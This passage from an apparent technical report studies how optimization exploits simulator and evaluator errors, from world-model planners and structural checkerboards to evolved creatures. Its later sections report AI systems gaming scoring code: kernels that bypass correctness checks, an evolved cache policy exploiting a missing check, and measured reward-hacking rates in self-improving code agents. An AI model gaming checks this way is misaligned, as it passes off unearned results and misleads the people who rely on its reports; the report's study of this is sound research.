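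Later work with learned models supports the mechanism. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents with no penalty and stopped each rollout when the model's uncertainty passed a threshold. When the threshold was the highest uncertainty found in the data, many rollouts ran for hundreds of steps, and the average score on 12 D4RL datasets was 80.1. Lowering it to the 90th percentile made rollouts much shorter, and the average fell to 22.5. The estimated values in the failed runs were far above the agents' actual performance.

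If model exploitation had caused these failures, the stricter threshold should have helped, since it kept rollouts where the model was more certain. Ni and colleagues, extending the analysis by Sims and colleagues, attribute the failures to short rollouts relying too heavily on the value at their end. With γ at 0.99, that value has a weight of 95% after five steps and 0.7% after 500. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also separates errors in values, which call for longer rollouts, from errors in dynamics, which call for shorter ones.

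Ni and colleagues also found tasks where a penalty helped. On the Hopper medium dataset, adding one raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, even though the agent already used long rollouts. Model error is a likely reason the penalty helped, though a penalty can also correct inflated values. Across the 12 datasets, a light penalty barely changed the average score and a heavy one lowered it to 57.4.

Models are much less accurate on some other benchmarks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested MBPO on tasks from OpenAI Gym, which includes the three robots in the table above, and from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. The agents could keep collecting real experience. MBPO did well on six Gym tasks but did no better than a random policy on six of 15 DeepMind tasks. The same learning algorithm without simulated data did better than a random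 policy on those six DeepMind tasks.

The model's error settled well below 25% of the size of the quantity it was predicting on the Gym tasks, but above 25% on the six failed tasks. For the hopping robots it exceeded 100%, worse than predicting zero every time. These errors occurred on the agent's own training data, so distance from the data cannot explain them. They are also too widespread to be a rare bug that a search had to find. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil caution that the link between model error and failure is hard to assess, and the gap between the benchmarks remained after they tried to correct overestimated values and improve the model.

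## Does longer search produce more false plans?

If selection on simulator errors makes plans fail, a longer search should replace good plans with failing ones even as its predicted scores improve. Tian and colleagues tested this by executing a planner's current plan after every round of search. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

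The experiments tested latent world models, which are learned simulators that work on compressed descriptions of images. An encoder network turns a camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A predictor network takes a latent state and some actions and outputs the latent state that should follow. To plan, engineers encode an image of the goal, run candidate action sequences through the predictor, and measure how far each predicted final state is from the goal's latent state. This distance is the predicted cost, and lower is better. The planner has no value function, so its failures can't come from the uncorrected value estimates that cause many failures in offline reinforcement learning.

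### Thirty executions per search

The clearest results come from DINO-WM on Wall, a task where an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner was CEM with its released settings of 300 sampled plans per round, 30 elites and 30 rounds. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks, and the model predicts one latent state per block. CEM returns the mean of its sampling distribution, so after each round Tian and colleagues executed that mean from the same starting state in the conventional simulator that defines the task. They also computed the plan's true cost by applying the planner's distance measure to the image the agent actually reached. Any gap between the predicted and true costs therefore comes from prediction error rather than a badly chosen score.

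Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The median predicted cost kept falling, while the median true cost rose after round 11.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, measured nearly the same curve for DINO-WM on Wall. In 250 runs, success peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds and fell to 35.6% after 30. The agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a fault specific to this model would appear in both studies.

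The decline was much smaller for LeWM, a compact latent world model. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, its success rate fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 after 30 rounds. On TwoRoom, another task with a door, it fell from a peak of 0.80 to 0.77. These drops amount to about eight and six problems out of 200, and chance alone would likely produce some drop from the best of 30 rounds.

### The adversarial rate

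Tian and colleagues look at the problems a planner solved in at least one round, and define its *adversarial rate* as the share of those that its final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%. The table lists all 13 combinations, with the final plan's success rate and the effect of the round-trip check, a repair described below.

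| Adversarial rate | Planner | Task and model | Success | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | MPPI | Wall, DINO-WM | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 52% | CEM | Wall, DINO-WM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 47% | CEM | Reacher, LeWM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 32% | MPPI | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 17% | MPPI | Cube, LeWM | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 16% | CEM | Cube, LeWM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 14% | CEM | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
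| 8% | CEM | PushT, LeWM | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 7% | CEM | TwoRoom, LeWM | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 7% | MPPI | TwoRoom, LeWM | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 6% | CEM | PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0% | CEM | PushT, DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0% | CEM | PointMaze, DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

A high rate does not by itself show that longer search makes plans worse. If a planner's plan had an independent 40% chance of success after every round, then over 30 rounds it would solve almost every problem at least once. Its final plan would still fail on 60% of them, even though its plans never got worse on average. On Wall, this can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate fell and the true cost rose. The evidence is less clear on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target. Zhang and colleagues got their best fixed-length result for LeWM on Reacher with all 30 rounds, so the 47% may largely reflect plans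 that switch back and forth between success and failure. But their planner replanned as it went, which could have hidden a decline within single searches.

### Wrong labels with a normal validation loss

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in position for each action. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

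To check the cause, they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. On a set of 50 problems, success was 0.84 after fine-tuning on the corrected labels and 0.42 after fine-tuning on the original ones. The two runs differed only in the labels, so the gap is strong evidence that the labels caused most of the failures on Wall. This result doesn't explain the 16% rate on Cube.

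The model's validation loss, its average error on held-out data, looked normal throughout, as one would expect if the held-out data had the same wrong labels. Even without such a fault, low prediction error can be a poor guide to planning performance. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints of LeWM on TwoRoom and found that the one with the lowest held-out one-step error was the worst planner.

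The missing-data view explains part of the Wall result. When Tian and colleagues clipped every sampled action to the range of the training data, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 37% and success rose to 0.52. But most of the failures remained, and on Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range, clipping left the rate at 16%.

### Why the decline came late

Keeping 30 plans out of 300 gives an elite fraction ρ of 0.1. Under the recursion for selection, a bug that outranks everything else and is always inherited becomes ten times as common each round. Success on Wall kept improving until round 11. For such a bug to take 11 rounds to fill the population, it would have to start in only one plan in a hundred billion, and a search that draws 300 plans a round would almost certainly never sample it.

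A bug would spread more slowly if resampling often lost it. If only 15% of a faulty plan's offspring stay faulty, the faulty share grows by half each round, and a bug that starts in one plan in a thousand takes 12 rounds to reach all the elites. The timing alone therefore can't rule out a rare bug on Wall, but the traced cause makes one unlikely. The model misjudges every movement there, and the error grows with the size of the action, so selection gradually shifts the whole distribution towards larger actions rather than multiplying a small faulty region.

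Early in a search, real differences between plans also limit the error. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from round 10 and 50 from round 20, then compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did. If the errors are unrelated to the true costs, these figures mean that the ratio of error variance to true-cost variance rose from about 0.18 to about 1.3.

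This could have happened without the errors growing. As CEM narrows its distribution, the candidates become more alike and their true costs move closer together. If the spread of the true costs shrank to 37% of its earlier size while the errors stayed the same, the carry-over would fall from 85% to 44%. Over the rounds, selection would then shift from depending mainly on true cost to depending mainly on error.

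This can't be the full explanation, because selection with a carry-over of 44% should still improve plans, only more slowly, whereas the median true cost on Wall rose. The average may combine problems where predictions still helped with others where a lower predicted cost meant a higher true one. Averaging also hides differences in timing between problems. About 83 problems had a working plan at round 11, but 122 had one at some round, so about 39 had one only at other rounds. Some searches may have gone wrong within a few rounds.

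The recursion's assumption that every faulty plan outranks every sound one is also doubtful. Tian and colleagues' results are consistent with it. They could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time. But Jia and colleagues also ran CEM with DINO-WM on Wall, and in 19 of its 25 failures the model gave a scripted path through the door a lower cost than any plan in the final population. Both findings can hold if a false plan has a lower predicted cost than the rough solutions the search has found, but a higher one than the best solution available. Jia and colleagues kept 10 elites instead of 30 and used different problems, so their failures may be of a different kind.

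### Checking a plan against its own prediction

One possible remedy is to detect false plans before executing them. Tian and colleagues tried this on problems that CEM had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or had turned adversarial. They evaluated each detection score by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

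Scores computed from the model's predictions did little better than that. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example reached 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63, respectively. Checks for unusually large or out-of-range actions did slightly better on Wall, at 0.61 and 0.63, but reached at most 0.56 on Cube. The search had already chosen plans whose predicted endings looked realistic and close to the goal.

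Jia and colleagues found the same weakness on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks. The planner's cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed on the images the arm actually produced, but 0.54 when computed on the model's predictions of those images.

Checking the middle of a predicted path can reveal errors that don't show at its end. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) used CEM to search over macro-actions, which are learned codes that each stand for a stretch of ordinary actions. They compared the predicted states with recorded ones at two stages. With the recorded macro-actions, the squared error was 0.081 at the first stage and 0.216 at the second. With the macro-actions CEM chose, it was 0.347 at the first and 0.011 at the second, so the predicted ending was nearly perfect but followed from a poor intermediate state. When the researchers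 kept the search close to recorded macro-actions, success rose from 38.7% to 48.7% on medium-range goals and from 15.3% to 32.7% on the most distant ones.

The *round-trip check* by Tian and colleagues uses all the predicted states. They trained a small network on real transitions to estimate the actions between two consecutive latent states. During planning, the network estimates the actions from each candidate's predicted states, and the planner penalizes the candidate if these estimates don't match the planned actions.

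The network estimates only the sum of each block of five actions, because the two states don't determine more than that. An agent that moves right by one unit five times ends up in the same place as one that moves five units at once and then waits. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover the sums explained 96% of their variance, while one trained to recover single actions did no better than guessing their average.

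Let c be a candidate's predicted cost and r the average squared mismatch between the planned and recovered sums. The planner then minimizes

c + β · (σ_c/σ_r) · r

where σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two quantities over the round's candidates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The check doesn't have to identify false plans reliably. It only needs to penalize a false plan more than a sound one by enough to cancel the model's mistaken preference.

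On Wall, the check raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, without correcting the labels. The carry-over at round 20 was 80% instead of 44%. Three alternatives did worse:

- Stopping CEM at its best round gave 0.56.
- Reading back single actions gave at most 0.64.
- Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of five predictors gave 0.61. Four of the five were retrained copies, and if they learned from the same wrong labels, they would tend to agree on the same error.

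The check helped in all seven settings with an adversarial rate of at least 14%, significantly in five of them. Success fell in five of the other six settings, most sharply for JEPA-WM on PushT, from 0.67 to 0.52. An engineer should therefore measure the adversarial rate before using the check. That requires executing up to 30 plans from the same starting state for each problem, which is easy in a conventional simulator but slow on a physical robot.

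Replanning reduced the check's benefit on Wall. The released procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins. By the second plan, CEM solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81% with replanning.

### More rounds and more candidates

Other studies find that extra rounds of search often stop helping, but they seldom find a drop as steep as the one on Wall. Cube shows a mild decline in two further studies, both with replanning. Zhang and colleagues got their best Cube result, 67.3%, with 10 rounds. A rule that ends the search when the predicted cost stops improving ran for 28 rounds on average and reached 63.3%. The rule fails in such cases because the search keeps lowering the predicted cost by exploiting simulator bugs.

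*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) looked for the smallest search budget that matched the performance of the full one. On Cube, all five planners tested did slightly better with less search. LeWM, for instance, reached 74% with 13% of the budget and 71% with all of it. The gaps were only two to five points, and the smaller budgets may look better than they are because the method picks budgets that performed well in testing. On Reacher, LeWM needed 80% of the budget to match its full-budget result of 82%.

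Planners that follow gradients show a similar pattern. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tracked one at 720 points in a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot. The true distance from the goal, in latent space, was 25.3 before any gradient steps, 23.0 after 10, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the model's average underestimate of that distance nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The last 60 steps produced mostly false progress, though they increased the true distance by only 0.6.

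Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied the number of planner updates at a single decision and kept everything else fixed. With 4, 8 and 12 updates, the planner solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. Both losses came with a lower predicted cost, but they occurred in the same scene, out of eight tested, so this is weak evidence of a general trend.

Adding candidates to each round, rather than adding rounds, sometimes helps a lot. In *EpicWorldModel* (2026), raising the number of CEM candidates above the default of 300 increased LeWM's success in a large maze from 54% to 74%, after which it levelled off. When Tian and colleagues tripled the candidates on Wall, success rose from 0.39 to 0.45, which was not a significant gain. Doubling the rounds instead lowered success to 0.28.

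Jia and colleagues can partly predict when a larger search will pay off. They call a failure a search failure if the model prefers a known solution to everything CEM tried, as it did in most of their PushT failures. Otherwise it is a scoring failure, because the model prefers at least one of CEM's plans or rates it equally. All the failures on Metaworld were of this kind. They then gave CEM four times as many candidates:

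| Task and model | Correlation of changes in predicted and real cost | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0.51 | 62 of 96 | 70 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.24 | 68 of 96 | 70 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | −0.10 | 45 of 112 | 43 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | −0.02 | 27 of 112 | 34 |

With each model, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but tasks with larger predicted improvements did not tend to have larger real ones. The rise from 27 to 34 could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

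PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways besides the accuracy of their models, so Jia and colleagues also degraded the model on PushT alone by storing the predictor's numbers with fewer bits. For DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. Because the tasks and the planner stayed the same, this is better evidence than comparing the two benchmarks that model error determines whether a search ends in overrated plans.

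### Measuring the contamination fraction

None of these figures measures the contamination fraction c, which counts candidates in the search's current distribution. The adversarial rate counts problems, using one returned plan for each, and excludes problems that no plan ever solved (26 on Wall). CEM also returns the mean of its distribution, which can work when many of the candidates around it are faulty, or fail when most of them are sound.

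Liu and colleagues came closer by executing several candidates from each of 300 states. The model's predicted final distance from the goal was too low by an average of 17.4 for plans produced by gradient search and 1.9 for action sequences taken from the training data. These averages don't show the share of candidates on which the model is badly wrong.

To measure c, one would have to define "badly wrong" in advance and execute every candidate in every round. On Wall, a candidate could count as faulty if the model predicts that it ends within the success distance of the goal but it actually ends outside that distance. The first round, before any selection, would give the base rate ε, and each later round would give c and the amplification factor c/ε. With 148 problems and 300 candidates each, the first round has 44,400 plans, of which about 44 would be faulty if ε were 0.1%.

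All 30 rounds would take about 1.3 million executions. Jia and colleagues executed 115,200 PushT plans in about eight minutes, including every candidate from rounds 1, 15 and 30, so the whole experiment would take about an hour and a half at that speed. They did this to check whether CEM had sampled a working plan, on a task where the model's errors cause few of the failures. Repeating the procedure on Wall, with the original and the corrected labels, would show how much of the rise in c comes from the label error.

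## Does it happen in hand-built simulators?

Search also concentrates on bugs in hand-built simulators. Evolutionary algorithms were already finding faults in physics engines in the 1990s, and gradient methods in structural engineering produce one faulty pattern so often that engineers have standard ways of preventing it. When a search exploits a learned simulator, the fault may lie in the training data, as it did with the wrong labels on Wall. A hand-written physics engine has no training data that could be wrong or that a search could move beyond, so if exploits come to dominate the results, the search must have concentrated them.

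Hand-built simulators refute the narrow form of the missing-data view, which holds that exploitation requires gaps in a model's training data. One could broaden the view by counting programmers' trials of an engine, on the motions they expect, as its data. A search would then do harm when it leaves the range that anyone has checked. Hand-built simulators can hardly refute this broader claim, because programmers tend to fix the bugs their trials reveal, so most of the remaining bugs lie outside the range they checked.

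### Free energy for evolved creatures

Karl Sims's swimming creatures, which gained speed by twitching small body parts, benefited from errors in the Euler method. This method treats an object's velocity and the forces on it as constant during each time step. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (2πfΔt)²

where f is the number of bounces per second and Δt is the length of a step. With steps of a millisecond, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. One that bounces ten times a second has 51 times its original energy after a second. A creature in water is more complicated than a spring, but if its error grew in the same way, selection could have reached the exploit gradually, even if no creature in the first generation used it.

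Nick Cheney and colleagues' soft robots probably evolved in a similar way. Their simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. A foot falling at one metre per second moves a millimetre in a one-millisecond step and a centimetre in a ten-millisecond step. If the ground pushes back like a spring, with a force proportional to depth, a foot that sinks ten times as deep receives 100 times the energy. The evolved robots had only a few cells and vibrated so strongly that they drifted quickly across the ground. Each lost cell would have lengthened the time step, so selection could again proceed gradually.

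Sims's jumping creatures had no such path, because the collision bug needed two corners of the body to touch in a particular way. Once a creature did this by chance, the exploit could have spread as in the recursion for repeated selection, if enough of its offspring inherited the same body and movement. Lehman and colleagues don't report how many creatures used an exploit in any generation, so the spread is an inference in all three cases.

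The bug in Robert Feldt's aircraft brake simulator was probably common among the early controllers. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to control the pressure on two drums holding the cable that stops an aircraft on a carrier. Controllers scored well if they put little force on the aircraft and its pilot, so a force large enough to overflow to zero earned a perfect score. Selection could not have approached the bug gradually, because braking harder lowered the score until the overflow occurred. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. Most likely, many of the early controllers already braked hard enough to cause an overflow, which left selection little to amplify.

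In another case, one program's exploit inflated the scores of all the others without being inherited. The GenProg algorithm repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. In one experiment, it scored each program by comparing the program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave every program an undeserved perfect score, so selection could no longer favor better programs.

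These stories are weak evidence of how often search exploits bugs. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The 90 submissions could have come from 180 experiments or from 90,000, and nobody had a reason to send in a run that found no bug. The accounts of these bugs also give no base rates. Zhou and colleagues did measure how often the PhysX bug occurred, but their study involved no search for high scores.

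A bug in the Atari game Q*bert is the best sign that such bugs can be very rare. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to train an agent to play the game. The agent found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and the points kept accumulating. This raised the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play. However, this was not model exploitation by this report's definition, because the agent's task was to play the game itself and the points were real.

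### Checkerboards in structural design

Engineers use *topology optimization* to decide where a part needs material. They divide the available space into a grid of small squares, called finite elements, and limit the total amount of material. Each square has a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). A program computes how much the part bends under a load and how that bending changes with each square's density, then moves material to where it adds the most stiffness. With the simplest elements, whose deformation depends only on the movement of their four corners, the finished design often contains areas where solid and empty squares alternate in a chessboard pattern.

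Díaz and Sigmund (1995), in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, traced the problem to an error in the computed stiffness. A short calculation shows that the computer model makes a checkerboard half as stiff as a solid sheet. In the model, squares exchange forces only at their corners, and each corner of a checkerboard joins two diagonally opposite solid squares. If the whole sheet stretches evenly, those two squares pull on their shared corner with equal and opposite forces, so an even stretch satisfies the model's equations. Each solid square then resists as it would in a solid sheet, but only half the squares are solid.

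No layout that uses half the material can be stiffer than that. Real stripes can match it, but only when pulled along their length, while the simulated checkerboard matches it in every direction. A real checkerboard has a stiffness close to zero, because squares that touch only at their corners have almost no material to carry a force from one to the next.

A random search would almost never find this pattern. If each square is solid or empty with equal probability, the chance that a 10 × 10 area forms a perfect checkerboard is 2 in 2^100, or about one in 6 × 10^29. Gradient methods find it because even a faint checkerboard improves the score. To discourage half-dense squares, many programs make stiffness proportional to the cube of the density, so an even sheet of density ½ has an eighth of the solid's stiffness. If the densities instead alternate between ½ + d and ½ − d, the computed stiffness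 is

⅛ + 1.5d²

times the solid's. The slope is zero when the densities are exactly equal, but any slight alternation makes it worthwhile to increase d. The computed stiffness keeps rising until d reaches ½, where the squares are fully solid or empty and the sheet appears four times as stiff as the even one. The bug region is therefore tiny, but the slopes lead towards it from layouts that look almost uniform.

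Making the squares smaller doesn't help, because the calculation gives the same stiffness for squares of any size and the search can produce a finer checkerboard. Splitting each square of a finished design into many elements reveals the fault, because the smaller elements can deform around the corners.

*Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reviews the cures. One is to use elements with extra points along their sides, which represent bending better. The most common is a filter that averages over neighbouring squares. One version averages the densities before the program computes the stiffness. Averaging over 3 × 3 squares changes a full checkerboard's densities to 5/9 and 4/9 and reduces its computed stiffness from 50% of the solid's to 13%, barely more than an even sheet's. The filter doesn't correct the elements' error, but it removes the layouts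 that benefit from it.

Checkerboard patterns are better evidence for the selection view than the anecdotes about evolutionary search. Their cause is known, their base rate can be calculated, and they appeared often enough in ordinary engineering work to need a survey of remedies. They also show that gradient-based search can concentrate a design on a simulator error without any population or inheritance.

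### Language models that rewrite programs

Several recent systems use a language model to mutate programs in an evolutionary search. The model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions, which a hand-written evaluator scores. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved several.

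On the first problem the researchers tried, the search exploited a flaw in the scoring code. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area. The evaluator computed the areas by numerical integration, which uses the function's height at a limited number of points, so the computed area can be far from the true one if the function varies wildly between those points. The search always ended up with highly irregular functions whose scores were impossibly high. The flaw was easy to recognise because mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411.

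On related problems, the researchers allowed only step functions with fixed step widths, and the search improved the previous bounds. They had also changed how AlphaEvolve searched, so the restriction may not fully explain the improvement. For some other problems, they wrote evaluators that used exact fractions, which are slower than ordinary computer arithmetic but have no rounding errors to exploit. In their conclusions, Georgiev and colleagues describe a general "cheating phenomenon" but don't say on how many of the 67 problems it occurred. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system, cites their experience when it tells users to design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand.

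In a better-known case, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and the company claimed that these ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard PyTorch code. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they bypassed the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code "in a number of cases".

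KernelBench, a widely used test of kernel-writing, has had a similar flaw. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that compute nothing but could pass the correctness check because the evaluator read their output from reused memory. Such a kernel can be faster than any kernel that does the computation, so if it passes, it ranks above all of them.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes in more detail how an exploit displaced a legitimate program. A language model stores information about the text it has processed in a KV cache, and an eviction policy determines which entries to delete when space is short. The researchers evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Their evaluator didn't check that a policy kept only the permitted number of entries. One run produced a policy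 that kept all of them and so lost no information. In another run, the leading program at iteration 1,073 used a legitimate scoring rule, but the search later discarded it. By iteration 1,264, the leading program was one that exploited the missing check. The researchers then added the check and retested the corrected programs.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns in general terms that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its flaw through the population. Its system, Vesper, has a second agent inspect each program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

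These cases support the selection view less clearly than Sims's creatures do, because a language model doesn't mutate programs at random. It may propose exploits often even before any selection, which would make the base rate high. *Kevin* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train language models to write kernels, found that a small model frequently copied the reference code. When the model couldn't write a correct kernel, these copies were probably the only attempts that earned a reward, so training reinforced them. A more capable model did this less, though it still left the hardest operations to the existing code. To separate the base rate from the effect of selection, researchers would have to record how often a model proposes exploits before it has seen any scores.

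A noisy evaluator can also inflate scores without any exploit. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes an attempt to use a language model to score programs produced by OpenEvolve. Repeated evaluations of the same program gave scores across the whole possible range, and the accidentally high ones interfered with the search. If scores were uniformly random between 0 and 10, the highest score among 100 equally good programs would be about 9.9. Scoring that program again would expose the error, whereas a program that exploits a deterministic bug gets the same false score each time.

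### Rates instead of anecdotes

A 2026 workshop paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured how often optimization improves a score without improving performance. Agents based on three language models repeatedly revised code using feedback from one set of tests, and the researchers checked the results on more realistic tests that the agents couldn't see. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimizations raised the visible score without a gain on the hidden tests. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 search steps to 57.8% after 100.

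These numbers don't have the bias of collected anecdotes, and the rise fits the selection view. But they include any improvement that fails to carry over, even from code that really does run faster on the visible tests and no faster elsewhere. So we can't tell from them how much of the rise came from bugs in the scoring code, or how rare those bugs were at the start.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) later reported an opposite result, using a process that repeatedly rewrites the software around a research agent and selects the versions that earn better grades. The researchers had the resulting agents speed up kernels in isolation, then inserted the kernels into programs that train neural networks to see how much of the gain remained. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, false gains became less common as the rewriting went on, even though the grade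 had never measured them. The test was small, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the change. The process also selected agents by how well they worked, not kernels by their speed, so it may have favoured habits that reduce false gains, such as careful checking.

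## Do gradient planners exploit errors more than sampling planners?

In structural design, gradient methods produced checkerboards that a random search would almost never have found. A stronger search might also find more of a learned simulator's errors, and so return worse plans. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, argue that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit these errors. They suggest this may be why planners seldom use gradients, although gradients work very well for training the models.

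Several experiments support the claim that unrestrained gradient planners exploit errors more than sampling planners do. The reason is less clear. Gradient planners may raise the predicted return further, or the model's gradients may be less reliable than its predictions.

### A plan that broke the pressure limit

Boney and colleagues began with a simulated chemical reactor in which three valves control two feeds and an outflow. The task is to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour as fast as possible while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals, the level at which the plant shuts down. The researchers recorded about half a million steps of conventional controllers tracking random targets, and trained a network on this data to predict the next measurements.

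They then planned 30 hours ahead, which required 300 settings for each of the three valves, or 900 in all. The search started from the conventional controllers' plan and took 10,000 steps with Adam, a common gradient method that adapts the step size for each setting separately. The resulting plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When the researchers ran it in the original simulation, the measurements differed greatly from the network's predictions and the pressure broke the limit.

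The reactor example shows that a gradient planner can exploit a model's errors even with plenty of data and only three valves to control. It doesn't show whether gradient planners exploit errors more than sampling planners do, because it includes no sampling planner.

### Adam against CEM

Boney and colleagues compared a gradient planner, Adam, with a sampling planner, CEM, on two simulated robots. They trained a model on five episodes of each task, optimized a plan with each planner from the same moment, and executed the plans without replanning. On Cartpole, where one motor has to swing up a pole, neither planner exploited the model. On HalfCheetah, where six joints have to make a two-legged animal run, Adam found plans whose rewards the model heavily overestimated. The model also overestimated the rewards of CEM's plans, but by less.

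The researchers attribute the contrast between the tasks to the number of action dimensions. At the planning horizons they used, a Cartpole plan has 25 numbers and a HalfCheetah plan has 180. But the Cartpole model was also very accurate after only a few episodes, which left less error to exploit.

They then tested the planners on HalfCheetah with replanning after every action. The models were three ensembles, each trained over 300 episodes. The table gives the average return over five test episodes per ensemble, with and without a penalty on unfamiliar plans.

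| Planner | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 2,865 |
| CEM with penalty | 12,967 | 3,216 |
| Adam | failed | – |
| Adam with penalty | 12,796 | 2,716 |

Adam's actions drove the physics engine into unstable states without the penalty, but Adam did about as well as CEM once the penalty was added. The penalty's benefit to CEM is less certain. The gain of about 2,000 would be 1.8 standard errors if the 15 episodes were independent, but episodes that share an ensemble are not fully independent.

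CEM also had an advantage in this test because it had collected the training data. Whenever CEM exploited an error during those 300 episodes, the real outcome went into the data, and the next round of training could correct the model. Errors that only Adam would find weren't corrected this way. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because in another experiment Adam collected its own data without a penalty, and it was very unstable and failed completely in the first episodes.

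### How the denoising penalty works

The penalty comes from a *denoising autoencoder*, a network trained to remove random noise. Boney and colleagues took short windows of recorded states and actions, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and trained a network g to recover the originals. The best possible denoiser moves each window x towards places where the data are denser:

g(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x)

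where p is the density of the noisy data. It barely moves a typical window, but moves an unusual one further. The planner therefore maximizes

predicted return − α Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²

where the sum runs over the windows in the plan and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a window is a single number, the data follow a standard Gaussian, and σ is 0.1. The best denoiser divides each value by 1.01, which moves it about 1% of the way to the mean. Because the penalty squares this distance, it is nine times as large for a value three standard deviations from the mean as for a value one standard deviation away. The planner chooses the more unusual value only if it adds enough predicted return to outweigh the larger penalty.

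On the reactor, the plan made with the penalty reached its targets in about ten hours, much sooner than the conventional controllers, and the measurements stayed close to the predictions. The penalty also works with CEM, which needs the penalty's value but not its gradient.

Penalizing the unfamiliar can limit learning. Agents trained with the penalty learned to run within a couple of episodes but stopped improving after about ten, which the researchers attribute partly to a lack of exploration. The penalty also can't detect errors in familiar situations, such as those that the wrong labels caused on Wall.

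The penalty can even miss some unfamiliar plans. If the recorded knee angles form two equal clusters around 60 and 120 degrees, the density between them is lowest at 90 degrees, but its slope there is zero. The best denoiser therefore leaves an angle of 90 degrees unchanged, and the penalty is zero. Boney and colleagues argue that planners will not exploit the autoencoder's errors, because the autoencoder learns the slope of the log density directly. That argument doesn't cover this case, because the denoiser makes no error here.

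### Stronger search or rougher slopes

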